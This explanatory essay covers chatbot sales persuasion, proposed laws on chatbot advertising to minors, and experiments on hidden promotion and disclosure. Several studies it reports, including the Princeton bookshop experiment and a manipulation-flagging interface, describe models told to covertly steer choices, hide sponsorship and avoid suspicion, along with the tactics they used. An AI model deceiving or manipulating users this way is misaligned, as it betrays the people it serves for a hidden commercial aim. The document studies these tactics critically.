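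Louis Rosenberg, a computer scientist, worries more about how a chatbot selects its messages than about any particular message. In *The Manipulation Problem*, a 2023 paper, he argues that a conversational agent can act as a control system around a person. A thermostat measures the temperature, compares it with a target and adjusts the heating until the two match. Similarly, a sales chatbot can make a pitch to a hesitant customer, check the reply for signs of doubt, change its approach and try again until the customer buys or leaves. On this argument, regulators should stop companies from using such a feedback loop to make a sale.

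The same learning can happen across many customers. Suppose an assistant tries three approaches, each on 10,000 hesitant runners. When it tells them that stock is low, 12 per cent buy. When it mentions that similar runners love the shoe, 15 per cent buy, and when it dwells on the risk of injury, 19 per cent buy. From then on it talks about injuries. Every statement may be true, so a list of forbidden messages wouldn't catch this.

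Kopp describes systems used by young people that learn both from the individual user and from other people's behaviour. These systems can store what worked on a user for the next chat. They personalise the method of persuasion as well as the product, stressing scarcity, popularity or emotion depending on the person. Deleting one child's records would change little, because the system's power comes mostly from patterns in other people's behaviour.

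If applied to sales, Kopp's proposed limits on what AI systems may do to minors would bar companies from optimising a system for how easily it can persuade a child.

A ban on all adapting to the user would effectively ban chatbots, because every useful conversation involves feedback. A tutor watches for confusion and tries another explanation, and a good assistant suggests a cheaper shoe if a runner says the first one costs too much. The rule therefore has to depend on the goal of the adaptation. It could forbid companies to adjust a chatbot's arguments using sales, commissions or time spent in the app as the measure of success, while allowing measures such as whether the shoe still fits well three months later.

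Such a rule would still treat chatbots more harshly than websites, which routinely test which headline sells more. Supporters can reply that a chatbot, unlike a headline, can answer a customer's objections. A ban also wouldn't make chatbots unpersuasive, since models learn a good deal about persuasion from ordinary human writing. It would only stop companies from improving that ability for use against their customers.

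Some existing proposals would partly interrupt the loop. The U.S. Senate's *Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026), as Democratic senator Ed Markey proposed it in August, would generally stop a chatbot from using a minor's personal data from earlier sessions in its answers. By default, a session would end after 12 hours without a message from the minor, or after three days in total. A parent could extend it to at most 30 days. The chatbot could still adjust its pitch within a session, but in most cases it couldn't use the fact that an appeal to loneliness had worked a month earlier. The bill would also ban companies from profiling minors' personalities and behaviour.

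### Advertising to minors

The same bill would ban chatbot advertising to minors. According to its findings, young people would find influence inside a chatbot's answers especially hard to recognise. A company that knows a user is under 18 could not set up its chatbot to advertise to them. Nor could the company set up the chatbot to recommend a product if a financial connection with the seller "materially" affects the recommendation's weight or credibility.

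The wording about weight and credibility closely follows the FTC's endorsement guides, which normally require such a connection to be disclosed. For minors, the bill would make the connection grounds for prohibition instead. If a 15-year-old asked about shoes for flat feet, a chatbot could recommend Brand A on its merits, but not if payment had influenced the choice, even if it disclosed the payment. However, the bill doesn't define "advertise", and a broad reading might stop a sports shop's own chatbot from promoting the shop's shoes to a teenager who had come to buy some.

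The U.S. Senate's *CHATBOT Act* (2026), as introduced in April by two Republicans and two Democrats, is much weaker on advertising. It would ban ads that rely on a minor's personal data, except ads that respond to the latest prompt or match the surrounding content. The 15-year-old's question about flat feet could therefore bring up a paid ad for Brand A immediately. The company couldn't use last week's confession about being bullied over weight to pick an ad, but it could use anything the teenager had just typed, however personal.

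The CHATBOT Act would also apply only to services whose primary function is to provide a chatbot. That covers ChatGPT but might not cover a chatbot inside Snapchat or Instagram, where many teenagers would encounter one. State attorneys general could sue over the bill's rules on parental consent and family accounts, but the introduced text would leave enforcement of the advertising ban to the FTC.

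The Senate Commerce Committee approved both bills in August 2026. The committee's *Cruz, Schatz's CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor* reports unanimous support for the CHATBOT Act. EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) welcomed the vote on Markey's bill but noted that the committee had weakened some provisions and removed private individuals' right to sue. According to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*, the House had already passed its own package of child-safety bills, which several senators called "toothless". The two chambers therefore still have to agree.

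The table sets out who each rule covers and when it applies.

| Technique | Rule | Who it protects | Date of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seriously harmful manipulation, deception or exploitation of vulnerability | EU AI Act, Article 5 | Everyone | 2 February 2025 |
| Claiming to be human | Washington's HB 2225 | All users of companion chatbots | 1 January 2027 |
| Emotional pressure to stay or spend | Washington's HB 2225 | Known minors, and users of companions aimed at minors | 1 January 2027 |
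| Simulated distress when the user leaves | Oregon's SB 1546 | Users the operator has reason to believe are minors | 2027 |
| Posing as a doctor, dietitian or attorney | Colorado's companion-chatbot law | Users of the chatbots it covers | 2027 |
| Posing as any licensed professional | GUARD Act | Users of most consumer chatbots | Bill; 180 days after enactment |
| Implying professional status; using chats to choose or tailor ads | People-First Chatbot Bill | All users | Model text; depends on each state |
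| Emotional traps; designing for dependence | China's rules on human-like AI | All users | Published as a draft in December 2025 |
| Advertising and paid recommendations | Youth AI Privacy Act | Known minors | Bill; committee approved it in August 2026 |
| Ads based on personal data | CHATBOT Act | Known minors | Bill; committee approved it in August 2026 |

### Should protection stop at minors?

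Most of the rules on emotional pressure and advertising protect only minors. Legislators have found such rules easier to agree on, and there are good reasons to treat children differently. Children have less experience of sales tactics and are often more impulsive, and many confide in chatbots. The findings in Markey's bill include an estimate that a third of teenagers have chosen an AI companion over a person for a serious conversation. Adults, however, are entitled to make choices that others think foolish, including paying for a chatbot that flatters them or acts as a romantic partner.

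The argument from adult choice works for some techniques but not for others. An adult may knowingly want romance or lavish praise from a machine. It is much harder to imagine an adult who wants a chatbot to lie about being a doctor, or to plead with them when they try to cancel. These tactics interfere with the choice the argument is supposed to protect. Washington already makes a similar distinction. Its ban on claiming to be human covers every user, but the state still lets companion chatbots make adults feel guilty about leaving.

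Age is also a poor guide to who needs protection. A recently widowed 70-year-old may be more attached to a companion chatbot than most teenagers are. SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC have collected lawsuits and press reports that describe serious harm to adults too, including delusions and suicide. Winters and colleagues cite such cases to explain why their model law covers all users. Some of the limits proposed for the Digital Fairness Act would apply only to minors, according to Ströbele Romero (2026) in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*, so the act may end up with a mix of rules for minors and rules for all users.

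To apply a rule for minors, a company also has to know who is a minor. Markey's bill and the CHATBOT Act would apply when the company knows a user's age or when the circumstances make it clear, but neither would require age checks, so a 15-year-old who writes like an adult may get no protection. Kopp adds that a system seeking the people most likely to respond can direct ads at teenagers even if no one chose to target them.

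Checking everyone's age would solve part of this problem but raise privacy concerns. The GUARD Act would require users of AI companions to prove that they are adults, for example with government identification or through their bank, and would bar minors from using companions. In *Tomorrow's U.S. Senate Vote*, McKinney (2026) explains that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, considers the Senate committee's child-safety bills censorious and bad for privacy. A ban on chatbots posing as doctors or pleading with customers who want to cancel can avoid the privacy problem by covering everybody, because the company then doesn't need to know anyone's age.

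## How far can a chatbot steer a purchase, and do users notice?

The case for audits, disclosure and bans is stronger if chatbots can change what people buy without users noticing. Salvi and colleagues, three researchers at Princeton University, published the most direct test of this in April 2026. They ran two experiments in which 2,012 American ebook readers each chose a free book.

### The bookshop experiment

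The researchers stocked the shop with 5,495 Kindle books, priced between about $3 and $10, from readers' lists of the best books of the 2010s and 2020s. Some participants used an ordinary search page. The rest described what they wanted to a chatbot, which searched the catalogue and showed them the five closest matches. The chatbot ran on one of five leading models of the time: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, or one of two Chinese models, Qwen3 235b and DeepSeek v3.2.

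Software picked a fifth of the displayed books at random and treated them as sponsored, so the sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the others. If promotion had no effect, people would choose a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time.

Four groups saw no label:

- **Search placement:** sponsored books came first on each page of results.
- **Chat placement:** the chatbot showed the sponsored book first, with the catalogue's own descriptions.
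- **Active persuasion:** the system prompt told the model to "strongly nudge" users towards the sponsored book and never to mention the sponsorship.
- **Covert persuasion:** the model had the same goal but also had to avoid suspicion, for instance by giving every book a description of similar length.

A fifth group met the active sales pitch with "Sponsored" labels, and chose sponsored books almost as often as the group without them.

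| | Search placement | Chat placement | Active persuasion | Covert persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose a sponsored book | 22.4% | 26.8% | 61.2% | 40.7% |
| Reported noticing any bias | 11.7% | 10.7% | 22.3% | 14.6% |
| Correct detection | 2.9% | 3.6% | 17.9% | 9.5% |
| Kept the book instead of taking $1 | 33.1% | 30.3% | 37.6% | 38.2% |
| Kept it after learning about the sponsorship | 31.8% | 27.0% | 32.4% | 33.0% |

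The chat format by itself made little difference, and the gap between the two placement groups is small enough to be chance. Telling the model to persuade raised the share of people who chose a sponsored book by another 34 percentage points. Under chat placement without that instruction, about 73 people in 100 chose an unsponsored book, so persuasion changed the choice of nearly half of them, assuming it put nobody off the sponsored book. The five models were about equally persuasive.

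The comparison does not fully separate the effect of biased book descriptions from the effect of having descriptions at all, because the chatbot in the placement group wrote none. Fair descriptions would probably not have favoured the randomly selected books, but a group whose chatbot described books without bias would have been a better baseline.

### How the models sold books

The researchers classified the tactics in every conversation. In the active group, the models used superlatives or emotional language more often about sponsored books than about the others, by 96 percentage points. They were also much more likely to link a sponsored book to the reader's stated tastes. Outright false claims were rare.

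The models also attached warnings or lukewarm remarks to unsponsored books much more often than to sponsored ones, and described many unsponsored books flatly, without giving a reason to read them. Conversations with more of these tactics were the most likely to end with the user choosing a sponsored book. This is only a correlation, because the models chose their own tactics, but it suggests that a shoe assistant might sell more of Brand A by remarking that Brand B "can feel a little stiff" than by calling Brand A superb.

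### Who noticed?

After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The correct-detection score is the share of the books a person named that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias. In the active group, 22.3 per cent noticed bias, and on average about 80 per cent of the books they named were sponsored, which gives the score of 17.9.

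About one person in ten reported bias even in the placement groups, and people in the search group identified sponsored books little better than by guessing. Some people will probably say they noticed bias whatever they have seen. The 14.6 per cent who reported it under covert persuasion is statistically indistinguishable from the rate in the placement groups.

These numbers may understate what people noticed. A reader may have seen the chatbot heavily praising one novel, taken this for enthusiasm rather than an attempt to sell the book, and so answered no to a question about bias.

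Concealment greatly reduced sales. For every 1,000 shoppers, active persuasion produced about 344 more sponsored choices than chat placement, while covert persuasion produced about 139 more. Active persuasion also led 116 more shoppers to report bias, compared with 39 more under covert persuasion. That is about three extra sponsored choices for each additional suspicious customer with active persuasion and three and a half with covert persuasion, so by this rough measure, concealment reduced sales and suspicion almost in proportion. Whether a company would accept fewer sales for less suspicion might depend on how much it feared a scandal and how much it wanted quick revenue.

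### The one-dollar test

Participants could then keep their book or give it up for $1. Salvi and colleagues had offered $2 in a pilot, but almost everyone took it. At $1, between 30 and 39 per cent kept the book, with no reliable difference between the groups. The researchers conclude that the models had really convinced people, because those who had only given in to pressure would have been more likely to give up their books.

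The steering may have worked because participants had little reason to choose carefully. All the books came from lists of favourites, and the chatbot offered only the closest matches to each request, so someone who ended up with the sponsored one may have lost very little. Participants also had little at stake, since about two thirds of them preferred a dollar to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40.

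The researchers then revealed the purpose of the experiment and which books were sponsored, and offered the same choice again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups. In the active group, this was a net loss of about one in seven of those who had kept it. The share fell by 3.2 points under chat placement, where the chatbot had only listed the sponsored book first, and by a negligible 1.2 points in the search group. People seem to mind hidden promotion more when it comes from a chatbot, but most of those who had kept their book still wanted it.

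### Ads woven into ordinary answers

People also use chatbots for tasks other than shopping, and an ad may be harder to spot in a meal plan than in a list of products. Tang, Sun and colleagues tested this with 179 people in *GenAI Advertising* (2024), later published as *Ads that Talk Back* (2025). Their chatbot guessed each user's age, interests and personality from the conversation, then chose a product related to the topic and worked it into its replies. Participants spent about half an hour on tasks such as planning meals or drafting a cover letter, and believed the study was about the chatbot's personality.

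Some participants got no ads, some got unlabelled ads, and some got ads with a small "Sponsored" link. Each version ran on either GPT-4o or the older GPT-3.5, which made six groups.

In each group shown ads, at least two thirds of participants noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant wrote, "I felt like it was just giving suggestions." Others assumed that the chatbot mentioned Coursera or LinkedIn because they were well known. Some mistook the advertisers' links for references and trusted the answers more because of them. In one case the chatbot inserted praise for the design service Canva into a teacher's cover letter. About half of the participants who were shown a "Sponsored" link did not notice it.

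People rated GPT-4o as more credible and helpful with unlabelled ads than without ads. With GPT-3.5, people felt more negative about the advertised products, so the better model seems to have made advertising more acceptable. Tang and Shin, two of the researchers, add in *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (2026) that the ads made the chatbot 3 to 4 per cent worse at many tasks. Some people therefore preferred an assistant that performed slightly worse.

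Each group had only about 30 people, so small differences between the ratings may be chance. The study also measured opinions rather than purchases. Twenty-seven people asked the chatbot about an advertised product, but only seven clicked on any link in its replies. The chatbot mentioned products nearly eight times in an average conversation. A company that advertised less often would annoy people less and be harder to catch.

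### A sales agent on 100 websites

Tannenbaum (2026), in *Selling in the Wild*, reports a field trial of Javo with real purchases. Javo is a sales chatbot that its makers fine-tuned on 4.6 million commercial conversations. Benjamin Tannenbaum is founder and chief executive of the company that operates Javo, and many of the participating websites came from his network of clients and agencies. The paper states that it claims no study registration, independent statistical review or outside ethics approval.

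The trial ran from May to September 2026 on 100 websites that sold things like furniture, coffee and hotel stays. Software randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors to groups and kept returning visitors in the same group. On most sites, 20 per cent of visitors saw no chatbot, 40 per cent could talk to Javo, and 40 per cent could talk to GPT-5.2 in an identical chat window with the same tools and rules. Twenty sites that already had human sales staff on live chat also sent some visitors to those staff.

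On the 85 sites that took orders or bookings, Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10.0 per cent compared with no chatbot (95 per cent confidence interval 5.1 to 14.9). Of the people who used the chat, Javo converted 21.6 per cent more into customers or sales leads than GPT-5.2 did, and about as many as the human staff did.

The shop also earned 16.9 per cent more per visitor with Javo than with GPT-5.2. If it earned $1.10 with Javo, it must have earned about $0.94 with GPT-5.2, which is, oddly, less than it would have made with no chatbot. A badly judged chatbot could put customers off, but the paper does not discuss this result.

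The size of the gap is also puzzling. Only 8 per cent of visitors used the chat, so the model could influence only them. If the number of buyers in that group rose by 21.6 per cent and each spent the usual amount, the group must already have accounted for about 78 per cent of sales for total revenue to rise by 16.9 per cent. The numbers are hard to reconcile unless Javo's customers spent much more per order.

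Reviewers also read 5,000 conversations from the trial without knowing which group each came from: 2,000 with Javo, 2,000 with GPT-5.2 and 1,000 with human staff. They looked for claims the shop's data did not support, discounts the shop had not authorised, and pressure tactics such as false scarcity and invented popularity. They found unsupported claims in 0.15 per cent of Javo's messages and 0.56 per cent of GPT-5.2's, and pressure tactics in 0.01 and 0.05 per cent respectively. Returns, cancellations and complaints were no higher with Javo than with no chatbot.

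On these figures, a chatbot can sell more without lying or bullying, perhaps because it helps people find what they want. In 82 per cent of conversations, Javo asked about customers' needs before recommending anything, compared with 61 per cent for GPT-5.2. Tannenbaum also cites an earlier experiment by Fang and colleagues on a large retail platform, where a chatbot raised sales by 16.3 per cent with no increase in returns.

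However, the reviewers did not look for the tactic associated with the most sponsored choices in the Princeton experiment. A chatbot that praised one sofa and gave lukewarm descriptions of the others could pass their review if every statement was accurate. The two studies also addressed different questions. Javo was openly the shop's chatbot and tried to get visitors to buy something, whereas the Princeton chatbot seemed neutral and tried to change which product users chose.

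### From a free book to a $150 shoe

The sponsored-choice rate for running shoes might well be lower than 61 per cent. The Princeton participants could not lose any money, whereas a runner about to spend $150 has more reason to compare prices, read reviews or try the shoes on. The researchers had also asked participants not to look the books up online, which removed an easy way to check the chatbot's recommendations.

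Chatbots could steer some expensive purchases more easily. Most people can tell from a short description whether a novel appeals to them, but few can judge an insurance policy, so they depend more on advice when buying one. Advertisers would also try to reach the people most likely to want their product, instead of leaving the match to chance. Salvi and colleagues think this targeting could make persuasion stronger. It could also give people more suitable products, so a higher sponsored-choice rate would not always mean more harm. The experiment does not show how readily people accept a plainly worse or overpriced product, which is the kind that would hurt the runner.

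The Princeton study took participants about 11 minutes, and months of use might change the effect too. Someone who has had good advice from a chatbot all year may trust its next suggestion more, or may have learned to recognise its sales pitch. The drop after the debriefing suggests that a company could lose goodwill when users discover hidden promotion, but the risk is small if few users discover it.

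The instructions were unusually forceful. The prompt for active persuasion included the line "Do not be afraid to be explicit", and both unlabelled persuasion prompts included an assurance that participants had agreed to be deceived. A model working for an ordinary shop would not get that assurance and might be less likely to comply. Yet mild prompting was enough for most models in the flight-booking test that *Just Ask for a Table* set out to reproduce.

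Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, tested whether a shopping assistant could favor a sponsor's product by choosing what to ask. A simulated shopper with fixed preferences honestly answered one question about two products, and a separate program recommended one without knowing which was sponsored. When the researcher gave the assistant a targeted instruction about what to ask, the program recommended the sponsored product 30 percentage points more often, and the shopper was slightly worse off on average. A milder commercial incentive did not have this effect.

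No humans took part, but the method would be easy to use on them. Suppose Brand A's shoe has excellent arch support but is expensive. An assistant could ask a runner whether support or weight matters more, and never mention price. The runner would answer honestly and get a recommendation that followed from that answer. The assistant would use no superlatives or criticism of competitors that might arouse suspicion.

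### A sceptic's case and a reply

Effects may be much smaller in live services. El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues (2026), in *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, had three language models write personalised ads for four demographic groups and ran them on Meta's platforms. The personalised ads did not get significantly more engagement than ordinary ones, and for some groups they got less. What people called appealing in surveys also sometimes differed from what they responded to in practice, which is a reason to be cautious about studies based on ratings, such as Tang and colleagues'.

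Chatbot recommendations also seem to have modest effects. In *From Prompt to Purchase*, Iannelli and Ai (2026) matched people's conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to their web browsing. They work for Scrunch AI, which sells this kind of measurement. Among people who had shown no recent interest in a brand before a chatbot recommended it, 7.2 per cent searched for the brand on Google in the following week, compared with 2.9 per cent in similar earlier periods. The share who visited the brand's pages on a retailer's site rose from 0.8 to 1.8 per cent. Similar brands that the chatbot had not named gained very little.

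The increase of one percentage point is not directly comparable with the much larger Princeton results, because everyone in the Princeton experiment had to choose a book, while most people who ask a chatbot about watches will not shop for one that week. Iannelli and Ai also studied ordinary conversations, in which no experimenter had told the chatbot to push a brand, and visits to retailers still more than doubled. The study could not observe purchases, and because the recommendations were not randomly assigned, some people may already have been leaning towards the brand.

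The Meta study tested single ads from older models, with no conversation in which the model could ask the reader questions or answer objections. It is good evidence that not all AI text is unusually persuasive, but weak evidence about how persuasive conversations are.

The sceptic has a stronger case about the size of the effect. The Princeton experiment leaves little doubt that a chatbot can redirect choices among similar products when its operator tells it to, and that most users won't notice. It is still unclear how far this extends to expensive goods. A better test would give each participant $200 to keep or spend, offer shoes that differed clearly in quality and price, and run for several weeks.

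## Does disclosure change what people choose?

The results of two experiments from 2026 seem to conflict. In the Princeton bookshop, telling shoppers which books were sponsored barely reduced the share who chose one. In a British study of political persuasion, showing people a chatbot's instructions halved its influence. Depending on why the results differ, a law that requires a "Sponsored" label might achieve much less than one that makes companies reveal their chatbots' instructions.

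### The labelled bookshop

In one version of their sales experiment, Salvi and colleagues warned 400 shoppers that the chatbot would promote some products, and labelled each promoted book "Sponsored". They still instructed the chatbot to push those books hard. Of these shoppers, 55.5 per cent chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2 per cent of those who got the same sales pitch without a warning or label.

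The difference of 5.7 percentage points is not statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the label had no effect. The 95 per cent confidence interval, adjusted for the number of comparisons, runs from a fall of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8. Telling the model to persuade had added 34.4 points to the sponsored-choice rate, so the label may have removed more than two fifths of that effect or none of it. The researchers had planned a sample large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. They also recruited the labelled group two weeks after the unlabelled one, so they did not assign people to the two groups at random. Even a 15-point fall would leave 46 per cent choosing a sponsored book, far more than the 26.8 per cent who did so when the chatbot merely listed it first.

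Correct detection rose from 17.9 to 35.1 per cent, which is low for people who had the labels in front of them. The researchers asked whether shoppers had noticed any "bias", and some may have seen a label without thinking of it as bias. Salvi and colleagues suspect that shoppers registered the label but did not connect it with the chatbot's arguments. The debriefing gives some support to this, because learning that the study was about manipulation by AI changed some labelled shoppers' minds even though the labels had already disclosed the sponsorship. The share who kept their book instead of taking $1 fell by 5.0 points, about as much as in the unlabelled persuasion groups.

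### One chatbot, three notices

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked each participant to rate one of 60 policies from 0 to 100. Participants then chatted with the model GPT-5.6-terra, which argued for the policy using facts and evidence, and rated the policy again. The server running the chatbot never received information about which group a participant was in, so the chatbot could not adapt to the notice.

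| Group | Card before the chat | Banner during the chat | Average shift towards the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure (509 people) | None | None | 12.6 points |
| AI-identity disclosure (494) | The chat partner is an AI, not a person | A reminder that this is an AI chatbot | 13.1 points |
| Intent disclosure (497) | The same, plus the position it would argue for, its instructions and its order to hide its aim | "this AI chatbot is instructed to change your opinion" | 6.3 points |

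The AI-identity disclosure made practically no difference. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used an equivalence test, which checks whether the data can rule out any effect big enough to matter. They decided in advance that a difference of less than 3.7 points either way would be too small to matter. They estimated the difference between the two groups at 0.06 points, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from −1.97 to 2.08, well inside those limits. The Princeton researchers ran no equivalence test on their label, and their interval is too wide to support a similar conclusion.

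Nearly 98 per cent of participants who saw the AI label remembered it afterwards, and 29.5 per cent of those who were not shown a label mistakenly remembered seeing one. Participants already knew that they were talking to a machine. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) also found that disclosing the source of advice had limited effects. Its participants could tell the styles of advice apart without a label.

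The intent disclosure cut the shift by 6.8 points compared with the AI label alone (95 per cent interval 4.4 to 9.3), and the estimated effect was in the same direction on all 60 issues. Participants who saw it argued back more in their heads and found the conversation more manipulative, but were not significantly angrier. Their persuasion knowledge rose by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale, which fits Friestad and Wright's model. However, the survey measured this knowledge after it measured attitudes, so it cannot prove that one caused the other.

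The study has several limits. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose issues on which an earlier chatbot had changed many minds, and tested only one model with one style of argument. Participants also had to stay for at least two rounds, whereas a real user who saw such a notice might leave at once. Some people who have just read that a chatbot wants to change their opinion may also be reluctant to admit that it succeeded. Measuring which book people choose is a better test in that respect, because it records what they did.

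### Why might the results differ?

A label shows which product is sponsored but not how the chatbot will argue for it. If Brand A's running shoe is labelled "Sponsored", the runner may discount the praise for it but still believe the chatbot's remark that Brand B "can feel a little stiff", because Brand B has no label. In the bookshop, lukewarm descriptions of the other books were more closely associated with sponsored choices than praise was, and a label on the sponsored book does not correct those descriptions. A notice that the shop has told its assistant to favour Brand A would give the runner reason to distrust the whole comparison.

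The effect of disclosure could also depend on the subject. Someone choosing a free novel may not care who paid to promote it. A shopper also has to choose something, whereas people with a political opinion can keep the one they have. And because a purchase is all or nothing, learning about a sponsorship might halve a reader's enthusiasm for a book and still leave it the most attractive of the five on offer.

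An experiment with investments suggests that low stakes are not the whole explanation. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, had participants choose between two funds that tracked the same imaginary index but charged different fees. Once someone had decided how much to invest, one fund was always worse, whatever the market did. If *x* is the amount invested in each period, *β* the fee on each purchase and *α* the share of the final value that the provider takes, the investor's return is proportional to

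(*x* − *β*) × (1 − *α*).

Suppose Fund A charges $1 per purchase and 3 per cent at the end, and Fund B charges $4 and 1 per cent. If someone invests $100 at a time, A comes to $96.03 (99 × 0.97) and B to $95.04 (96 × 0.99), so A is better. At $200 a time, B is better. Few people would see this at a glance, so advice could help or mislead them.

A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people choosing it by 23.6 percentage points, compared with no advice. When it promoted the worse fund, the share choosing the better one fell by 29.3 points. Greubel and colleagues then told another group of investors that the chatbot belonged to their bank and that the bank had a financial interest in their choice. A participant playing the bank earned a bonus if the investor picked the promoted fund. The chatbot remained just as influential, even though its advice could cost people money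 and the correct answer was clear. This weakens the case for rules that only require a company to disclose a commercial tie. The result is consistent with the idea that people need to know what the chatbot is trying to do, but the experiment did not test a notice that quoted the chatbot's instructions.

Another possible reason is that the British card revealed an order to conceal, which would make most people suspicious. The labelled bookshop chatbot had no such order to reveal. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that they tested the intent, the method and the concealment order together. A company that had to publish its instructions would probably delete any concealment order. The instruction "Recommend a Brand A shoe first wherever one is suitable" looks much less sinister on its own, so a disclosure law might achieve less than the experiment suggests.

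The bookshop chatbot was also told about the label, and occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. Otherwise it used nearly the same tactics as the unlabelled version, so this probably explains little of the difference.

### An experiment that could settle it

Researchers could separate these explanations by giving everyone the same chatbot, with an order to favour Brand A's shoes and hide that aim. Shoppers would see one of four things:

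- no notice
- a "Sponsored" label
- the instruction to favour Brand A, without the concealment order
- the full instructions

Other participants would discuss a policy with a chatbot and get equivalent notices, with a label saying that a campaign had paid for the chatbot. If quoting the instruction to favour Brand A reduced persuasion much more than the label did, and the same happened with the policy, the content of the notice would probably explain the difference. If quoting instructions reduced persuasion only in politics, the subject would matter more. If only the full text reduced persuasion, people would mainly be reacting to the concealment.

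The experiment would need about 1,170 people per group, nearly three times as many as in the Princeton study, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 61.2 to 55.5 per cent. With eight groups, it would need more than 9,000 people.

### What happens when human advisers disclose

Lawmakers relied on disclosure long before chatbots. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah note in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually all policies on conflicts of interest, from auditing to finance, include it. Experiments on human advisers are less encouraging about disclosure than its wide use suggests.

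*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that people do not discount biased advice enough even when they know about the bias, and that disclosure can make the advice more biased. The experiments used guessing games, such as estimating the value of a jar of coins, in which some advisers earned more if the person they advised guessed too high.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a jar holds $16 and the adviser, whose interest is secret, suggests $20. The guesser believes it and guesses $4 too high. If the adviser has to disclose the interest, they might suggest $25 instead. The guesser is now more sceptical and takes off $3, but the resulting guess of $22 is $6 too high, which is worse than without disclosure.

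After disclosing a conflict of interest, an adviser might exaggerate more because they expect the listener to discount the advice and want to make up for it. They might also feel entitled to push harder because the listener has had a fair warning, an effect called moral licensing. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) tested both explanations in follow-up studies. Disclosure can also put pressure on the listener. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020), a review of this research, describes experiments in which people felt obliged to follow advice they distrusted, because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure eased when they could decline quietly. Most people can probably ignore a shopping chatbot without embarrassment, but someone attached to a companion chatbot may find it harder.

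Later studies were more favourable to disclosure. Cain and Banker discuss work by Koch and Schmidt, who found that disclosure reduced bias when listeners got feedback and advisers could build a reputation. Church and Kuang found that it helped when listeners could punish bad advice, and Sah found that it helped when advisers followed a norm of putting clients first. Cain and Banker object that the advisers in these experiments were often caught in obvious lies, whereas real advisers are more likely to give biased advice that they believe or could plausibly claim to believe. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy studied advisers with reputations to protect and still concluded that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse. They add that a mandate may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

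In the Princeton experiment, a language model that knew about the label did not exaggerate more. Its descriptions of sponsored books were on average 64 words longer than those of other books, compared with 67 words longer without the label. But by rewriting the prompt or rewarding the system for whatever sells best despite the label, a company could make the model exaggerate more, as human advisers did.

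A label would leave shoppers better informed, but it could also increase sponsored sales. Suppose a shop tells its chatbot to sell subtly because it fears exposure. Once the law requires a label, the shop no longer has a reason to hide the persuasion and can switch to an open hard sell. In the bookshop, covert persuasion of this kind led 40.7 per cent of people to choose a sponsored book, while an open hard sell led 55.5 per cent to choose one. The Princeton researchers tested these two groups at the same time, and the difference of 14.8 points is statistically significant.

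Disclosing a conflict seems to work best when the lies are obvious, and obvious lies are also rare in chatbot sales. But quoting the chatbot's instructions removes the plausible excuse that Cain and Banker describe. A shop can't easily claim that its assistant just happened to recommend Brand A if the runner can read the instruction to do so.

### Naming the tactics as they appear

Disclosure can also happen during the conversation. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) built an interface that points out manipulative tactics as a chatbot uses them. They tested it on 488 American adults who sought advice on topics such as managing money. The chatbot secretly tried to steer them towards something harmful, such as a risky financial decision.

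After the third reply, users of the interface saw a notice that the chatbot might be manipulative. From then on, a small tag under each suspect reply labelled the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. When users clicked on the reply, the interface highlighted the relevant phrase, named the tactic, such as flattery or false scarcity, and explained how it might work and what hidden aim it might serve. A summary listed the tactics used so far. The researchers had dropped an earlier, more detailed panel after interviewing 12 people, who found it overwhelming and rarely used it.

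People without the interface moved 15.3 points on a 0 to 100 scale towards the belief the chatbot was promoting. Those with it moved 3.3 points, 78 per cent less. They also thought the chatbot less ethical and its advice more biased. The fall in their intention to follow the advice was smaller, so some people may notice manipulation and still go along with it.

Few users of the interface confronted the chatbot. They carried on without resistance in about 40 per cent of their messages and challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5 per cent. They disputed what it said about six times as often as they challenged its motives.

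The experiment did not test the parts of the interface separately, so it is unclear which one helped. The opening notice alone might account for most of the effect. The experiment also did not test the interface with an honest chatbot, where the tags might make people reject good advice. The chatbot pursued only harmful aims, which had produced the largest shifts in earlier work, so the interface might make less difference against subtler aims.

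The main practical obstacle is that the interface got its information from the chatbot itself. Before each reply, the model recorded its tactic and aim, and the interface displayed them. When the researchers tried to identify tactics from the text alone, a separate AI classifier barely agreed with human reviewers. A retailer could build such an interface for its own assistant, but it has little reason to tell customers "this sentence uses false scarcity". So either a law would have to require access to the chatbot's record of its tactics and aims, or an outside developer would need a much better classifier.

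### Repetition and children

The Princeton, British and advice experiments each measured the effect of a notice in a single session. A runner who uses a shopping assistant every week might be alarmed by the first notice but ignore the fiftieth. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that the effect of their disclosure may weaken as people get used to it. *The Transparency Trap* (2026), an exploratory study, reports signs that people stop noticing standard AI disclaimers, as they do with banner ads. Some participants took the disclaimers as a sign of honesty and trusted the system more.

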